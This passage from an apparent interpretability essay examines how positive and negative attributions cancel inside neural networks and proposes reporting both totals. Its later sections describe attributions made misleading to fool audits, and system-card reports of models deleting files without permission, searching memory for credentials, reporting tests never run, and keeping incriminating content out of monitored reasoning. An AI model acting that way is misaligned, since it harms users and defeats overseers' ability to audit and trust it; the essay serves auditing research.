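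| Neuron 13 in a digit classifier | 16,384 paths to one logit | Strong paths of both signs | Contributions by path, removal by sign | Yes, for one hand-picked neuron |
| Attribution patching | Direct and indirect effects, positions, prompts | Some important neurons and edges | Exact patches, scores by position | Sometimes; estimation error also played a part |
| Adjacent layers | What a layer writes anyway, and its damping | Damping that almost any vector receives | Replacing the write with unrelated vectors | Mostly generic, not rejection of content |
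| Pruned circuits | Everything outside the circuit | Omitted parts with large effects | Removing chosen subsets | Probably in part; some may be noise |

### A reporting format

The accounting table for derivatives shows the gross amount, the net amount and every subtraction between them. An attribution could come with a similar table. The format below is a proposal, not an existing standard. Economists' cost-sharing formulas are a forerunner of integrated gradients, but they divide up a total and don't determine which parts of it may be offset.

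This table covers the hierarchical task on Pythia-410M, where Wang found the closest cancellation between writers and cancellers. The totals are contributions, so they have the opposite sign from the changes caused by removal.

| Item | Entry |
| --- | --- |
| Quantity explained | Log-probability of the correct label minus that of the wrong one, in nats |
| Positive total | +0.25, from eight writers |
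| Negative total | −0.29, from six cancellers |
| Net | −0.04 |
| Measured contribution of the whole set | 0.00 |
| Cancellation ratio | 14 |
| Netting set | 14 of the model's 384 heads, averaged over 500 prompts |
| Level of detail | Two groups of heads |
| Baseline | Head outputs of zero |
| Largest item on each side | The two groups themselves |

The fifth row is needed because ablation effects, unlike the values of two contracts, may not add up. With average outputs as the baseline instead of zero, the two groups contribute +0.34 and −0.29, which sum to +0.05, but the measured contribution of the whole set is +0.17. The cancellation ratio is still about 13, so a reader would not notice the discrepancy from the ratio alone.

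The netting set needs the most explanation. 22 heads passed Wang's significance test, but the table leaves out the eight with direct effects smaller than 5 percent. The table also averages over the four hidden rules, so opposing effects under different rules have already cancelled.

The last row is uninformative here because each side has only one item. Listing single heads would be better, but they would have to be measured the same way as the totals. Head 4 in layer 11 has a direct contribution of −0.216, which isn't a share of the −0.29 because the −0.29 comes from ablation. The row would help with Shu's division of paths in Llama. It would list −12.7 for paths through late attention alone and +6.0 for paths through both attention and MLPs, showing which paths oppose each other.

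The first row matters because a component's contribution can change sign when the output measure changes. When Wang replaced the writers' outputs with averages, the readout fell in every setting, but accuracy on the modular task rose.

If the figures are estimates, the table should also name the attribution method. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, used two methods to look for circuits for six tasks in five language models. One was attribution patching with slopes averaged between the two prompts, and the other replaced the gradient with a signal that conserves the total from layer to layer. They measured the overlap between two circuits as the number of components in both divided by the number in either. The two methods' circuits for the same task had an average overlap of 0.23. The first method's circuits for two different tasks had an overlap of 0.56, so the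 choice of method made more difference than the choice of task.

### Where the comparison with finance fails

Gruić and colleagues can state exactly what is offset in the BIS figures because the law defines which contracts form a netting set. Researchers have no such law for deciding which contributions inside a neural network they may offset.

Within one run of a model, direct contributions to the same logit offset each other because the model adds them before it makes a prediction. The model never adds contributions from different prompts. A head that adds 2 to a logit on one prompt and subtracts 2 on another has affected both predictions, even though its average contribution is zero. Averaging over prompts is therefore harder to justify than summing within a run, at least when the question is whether a head matters. Even within a run, the offset lasts only while both contributions are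 present, so the net figure is a poor guide to what will happen if someone edits or removes one of them.

Finance also has a natural unit, the contract, while a researcher can divide a network into layers, heads, neurons or paths, and finer divisions can raise the gross attribution but never lower it. The problem remains even if everyone agrees to count by neuron. Suppose someone adds two identical neurons to a network, except that one adds 1,000 times its activation to the output and the other subtracts the same amount. The network still computes the same function on every input, but its gross attribution by neuron is much larger whenever the pair is active. Ablation would confirm that each neuron has a large effect, because removing either one alone would ruin the output, even though removing both would change nothing.

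A third difference, in how double-counting is handled, is easier to fix. When two dealers trade with each other, both report the trade, and the BIS corrects for this in its default figures. Gross attributions can also double-count. In a network without shortcuts, each layer accounts for the whole change in the output, so adding the gross attributions of two layers would count every path twice. Liu and colleagues take their totals over a cut, which is a set of components that every path crosses exactly once. Anyone reporting a gross figure should state which cut they used.

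### Why a high ratio proves nothing by itself

Suppose that n contributions all have size a and that a coin toss decides the sign of each. The gross attribution G is always na. The net attribution N varies, but its average square is easy to calculate. If sᵢ is +1 or −1, then

$$\mathbb{E}[N^2] = a^2\sum_i \mathbb{E}[s_i^2] + a^2\sum_{i\ne j}\mathbb{E}[s_i s_j] = na^2$$

The second sum is zero because the signs are independent. N is therefore typically about √n × a in size, and the cancellation ratio is about

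$$\frac{na}{\sqrt{n}\,a} = \sqrt{n}$$

With 100 contributions of size 1 and random signs, G is 100 and the size of N is typically around 10, so the ratio is around 10, but it varies widely. The median size of N is 6, for a ratio of about 17. The size of N is at most 10 in 73 percent of cases and at most 2 in 24 percent, so ratios of 50 or more are common. N is exactly zero in 8 percent of cases, so the ratio has no finite average and √n is only a typical value.

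A ratio of 10 among 100 parts is therefore about what random signs would give. The twelve-layer model that Oskin studied has 46,080 components and a typical ratio of about 41. Equal contributions with random signs would give about 215. Real contributions are unequal, which lowers that random-sign figure, so the comparison doesn't show that the signs are more aligned than chance. But it does show that a ratio of 41 is weak evidence that the components systematically oppose each other.

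The same reasoning applies to the digit classifier, where Liu and colleagues found ratios roughly three times as large for paths as for connections between the first two hidden layers. Each connection is the sum of 128 paths to a logit. If those paths had equal sizes and random signs, the ratio would rise about fourteenfold. Inactive neurons and unequal sizes reduce the expected increase, but a threefold rise doesn't require any special arrangement of the paths. The stronger evidence for neuron 13 came from removing its positive and negative paths separately.

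For contributions of unequal size, the typical ratio under random signs is about

$$\frac{\sum_i |c_i|}{\sqrt{\sum_i c_i^2}}$$

This can mislead when a few items dominate. For +8, −7.5 and +0.5, the formula gives 1.5, far below the actual ratio of 16. But these three sizes allow only four sign assignments, not counting those that reverse every sign. One gives a ratio of 16 and another gives a net of exactly zero, so half of all random assignments cancel at least this closely. A safer method is to keep the sizes, randomise the signs many times and count how often N is at least as close to zero as the observed N.

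If the real ratio still stands out, something is probably balancing the positive and negative contributions, but that balance could be a generic by-product of training, like most of the damping between adjacent layers. A low ratio doesn't rule out a mechanism. In the modular task on Pythia-1B, the ratio was 1.5, but removing the cancellers still raised the readout by 0.21 nats.

### The condition number of a sum

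The cancellation ratio already has a name in numerical analysis, where it is the condition number of a sum. It gives the largest factor by which adding the terms can magnify their relative errors. Suppose that each contribution cᵢ has a relative error δᵢ no larger than ε. The error in the net figure is then

$$\Big|\sum_i c_i\delta_i\Big| \le \varepsilon\sum_i|c_i| = \varepsilon G, \qquad\text{so}\qquad \frac{|\text{error in }N|}{|N|} \le \varepsilon\,\frac{G}{|N|}$$

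When the gross contribution is 16 times the net, errors of 1 percent in every contribution can change the net by up to 16 percent. Independent errors partly offset each other, so the actual change is usually smaller.

Rounding makes the ratio of 14 for Pythia-410M imprecise. Wang gives figures to two decimal places, so the unrounded positive total could be anywhere from 0.245 to 0.255 and the negative total anywhere from −0.285 to −0.295. The net could then be anywhere from −0.03 to −0.05, and the ratio from 11 to 18. But each total is known to within about 2 percent, apart from sampling error.

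The number format also matters, because cancellation magnifies rounding error relative to the sum. Many language models run in bfloat16, a 16-bit format that can round a number by up to about 0.4 percent. At a gross-to-net ratio of 41, rounding the contributions could change their sum by up to 16 percent. Wang ran the models in 32-bit precision, where rounding at a ratio of 14 would change the sum by less than one part in a million.

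Percentages of a net figure are just as sensitive, as Dam and Gopalakrishnan's results for Llama-2-7B showed. If D is the damping, m the net cancellation and ρ the ratio of the real write's damping to a random vector's, the share of the cancellation that would remain at the random vector's rate is

$$1 - \Big(1 - \frac{1}{\rho}\Big)\frac{D}{m}$$

In that model D/m is 3.9, so a 15 percent difference in damping becomes a 60 percent difference in the cancellation. Such results would be easier to interpret if a report gave the shares of the damping as well as the shares of the net.

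The condition number indicates how far to trust the net figure. It depends only on the sizes and signs of the contributions, so it doesn't show why they cancel.

### Tests for a cancellation

Five kinds of test appeared in the cases, and each leaves a different alternative open:

| Test | What it can show | What it leaves open |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Removing each side alone, then both | Each side has a real effect, and whether the effects add up | Compensation elsewhere; pairs that cancel on every input |
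| Content-free comparisons | Whether the opposition depends on what it opposes | Selectivity too weak or too rare for the test to detect |
| New inputs | Whether the signs hold beyond the original prompts | Why the two sides oppose each other |
| Finer divisions | Where the cancellation happens | Whether more cancellation than chance is present |
| Adversarial subsets | Omitted parts that matter in some combination | Noise, if the search has enough freedom |

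It is best to start by removing each side separately, because this gives the two totals to report. However, one side can't always be removed cleanly. Dam and Gopalakrishnan edited MLP weights to try to remove the damping of the previous layer's write. On new documents this lowered the damping by 24 to 41 percent, but it also lowered what the MLPs would have written in that direction anyway. The cosine between adjacent writes therefore rose by at most 0.048 in seven models. Setting closed gates to zero worked far better than editing the weights.

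Removing any large set of components also does some general damage, so the test needs a control. Li and Subramani compared each circuit with a random set of components from outside it, matched in number and type. They defined necessity as

$$\text{necessity} = \frac{\text{accuracy without the random set} - \text{accuracy without the circuit}}{\text{accuracy of the intact model}}$$

If accuracy is 90 percent for the intact model, 72 percent without the random set and 36 percent without the circuit, the necessity is 0.4. Circuits made of attention heads and whole MLPs passed this test on most tasks. They did poorly on a stricter test, which removed the circuits for other tasks instead of random sets. On average, removing a task's own circuit did only 0.7 percentage points more damage than removing the others with one attribution method, and 5.4 points more with the other method. Many of these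 components matter to almost everything the model does. For a group of cancellers, the equivalent control would be to remove heads that suppress the answer on some unrelated task.

Content-free comparisons also need an artificial effect of known size as a control. Without one, a failure to find selectivity could mean only that the test was too weak. Dam and Gopalakrishnan's replacement test, for example, missed most of the context-based rejectors they had planted.

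New inputs can show whether a result was an accident of the sample. Wang tested the same writers and cancellers on five further random splits of the prompts, with 500 prompts in each test, and the two groups had opposing effects every time. A researcher can also test the proposed mechanism with inputs on which the cancellation should fail if the mechanism is real. In the retina, inhibition cancels excitation where the light is uniform but not at an edge, so the cell's output marks the edges. Liu and colleagues also cite a car detector in an image classifier. Wheels in the lower part of its view excite it and wheels in the upper part inhibit it, while windows have the opposite effects. Moving the wheels from the lower part to the upper part should therefore reverse their contribution. Two identical neurons with opposite output weights would cancel on every input, so this kind of test can identify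 a pair whose neurons each have an effect when ablated separately but have none together.

A higher gross attribution at a finer level isn't evidence of a mechanism unless it exceeds what random signs would produce. Finer divisions are more useful for finding which parts oppose each other, but the results may apply to only a few inputs. Li and Subramani built a separate circuit for each of 1,000 examples of a task and looked for parts that appeared in at least half of them. With one attribution method, these shared parts made up 89 percent of a typical example's circuit when the circuits were built from heads and MLPs, but only 4 percent when they were built from neurons. The neuron circuits were more specific to their task, so neither level is simply better.

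An adversarial search is the easiest test to misread, because a search with enough freedom finds large effects even in noise. To guard against this, Bushnaq and colleagues use one subset for a whole batch of prompts. A researcher can also choose the subset on one set of prompts and measure its effect on another. If the signs are noise that varies from prompt to prompt, most of the effect should disappear on the second set.

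### Attributions made misleading on purpose

Cancellations can arise by accident or through training, but a model's developer could also produce a misleading attribution deliberately. In *Fooling Neural Network Interpretations via Adversarial Model Manipulation*, Heo, Joo and Moon (2019) retrained image classifiers so that their attribution maps highlighted irrelevant parts of the picture, with little loss of accuracy. In *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2020) targeted two methods that calculate attributions by testing a model on altered copies of an input. They built classifiers that relied on race for real records but made innocuous predictions on the altered copies, so the attributions often failed to show that race was the most important feature.

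These demonstrations concern image and tabular classifiers and don't depend on opposing contributions. But reporting only a net figure gives a developer more ways to hide an unwelcome contribution. The simplest is to choose a level of detail or a set of prompts at which the contribution happens to cancel, which requires no change to the model. A developer could also train the model to have a second route that offsets the contribution during an audit but not in ordinary use.

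Publishing gross figures would expose some of these tricks, but gross figures can be manipulated too. Adding pairs of neurons that cancel on every input can inflate G until a real contribution looks small by comparison, and merging neurons can lower G. Outside auditors protect themselves better by choosing the prompts, the baseline and the level of detail than by insisting on either net or gross figures.

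### Current practice in system cards

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6, a report on the model's abilities and safety, lists attribution graphs among the tools for investigating the model's behaviour. It also lists features from sparse autoencoders, which re-express a model's activations as a large set of features, only a few of which are active at once.

In April, Anthropic used gradient attributions in some cases to find features that affected Claude Mythos Preview's output. To study destructive actions, such as deleting files without permission, the researchers steered the model by adding vectors for emotions or personality traits to its residual stream, and measured how often it then took a destructive action. Their main chart shows signed effects, calculated as the rate of destructive actions with positive steering minus the rate with negative steering.

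That difference is a net figure, so it would not reveal a feature that suppresses an action when steered in either direction. Anthropic found one when it steered along a feature for unsafe and risky code, in a session where the model had searched a computer's memory for login credentials. Negative steering made the model pursue the task by ordinary means, without considering the search. Moderate positive steering also reduced the searching, because the model more often stopped and refused. If the model had searched in 80 percent of runs and steering in either direction had cut this to 30 percent, the difference would have been zero. The card shows the rate at each steering strength for this feature, so both effects are visible.

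In some other settings, moderate positive steering made the bad behaviour more common, but stronger steering made it less common. A gradient measures the response to a very small change, so it could have the wrong sign for a large one. The effects of individual features also often changed during post-training, the stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant. A signed figure therefore needs to be accompanied by the size of the intervention and the model version.

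Anthropic's *System Card* (September 2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 uses a natural language autoencoder, which turns an activation into a description in words, in its section on model internals. In one session, the model reported the results of tests it had never run, and the description of its activations included the phrase "inventing a narrative of having run the experiment". This description is useful evidence about what the model represented at that point, but it has no sign or size, so it doesn't show how much the representation contributed to the false report.

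Neither of these analyses gives the positive and negative totals behind a net attribution. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) relies mainly on behavioural tests and on monitoring the model's actions and written reasoning. It reports that the model is less likely than its predecessor to include incriminating information in that reasoning, and that this makes other auditing techniques more important. If auditors come to use attributions for this purpose, it will matter more whether a small net figure means that a component did nothing or that its positive and negative contributions cancelled.

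### Costs

Calculating the positive and negative totals takes almost no extra computation when a researcher already has the list of contributions, since it requires only two sums instead of one. The tests take more. Removing each side separately and then both together requires three interventions instead of one, and a control set adds more. Testing every combination is impractical for all but the smallest sets. The 14 heads in the reporting table have 16,384 subsets, and Liu and colleagues point out that the full causal effect of one path among k involves 2ᵏ⁻¹ different contexts.

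Finer levels of detail also require more computation. The models that Li and Subramani studied have between 234 and 1,188 heads and MLPs, but between 229,376 and 350,208 neurons. Exact interventions require a separate run for each neuron.

A ten-row table for every attribution would make the important ones hard to find. Such a table makes most sense for figures that support a claim of absence, such as the claim that a component plays no part in a behaviour or that a circuit has left out nothing important. For other figures, a positive and a negative total beside the net would usually be enough.

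False alarms are probably the largest drawback. If each neuron's effect were the sum of 100 contributions of equal size and random sign, a cancellation ratio threshold of 10 would flag most neurons, and a threshold of 50 would still flag about a quarter. The ratio can also be high when the positive and negative totals are both tiny, and those cases are rarely worth investigating.

The smaller of the two totals, which Dejl and colleagues use as their conflict score, is a better first filter than the ratio because it is in the units of the output. For the heads in Pythia-410M it is 0.25 nats, enough to change the odds of the correct label by 28 percent. Whether that justifies three more interventions depends on the claim, but a researcher can compare it directly with the effects of other components, which isn't possible with a ratio of 14.
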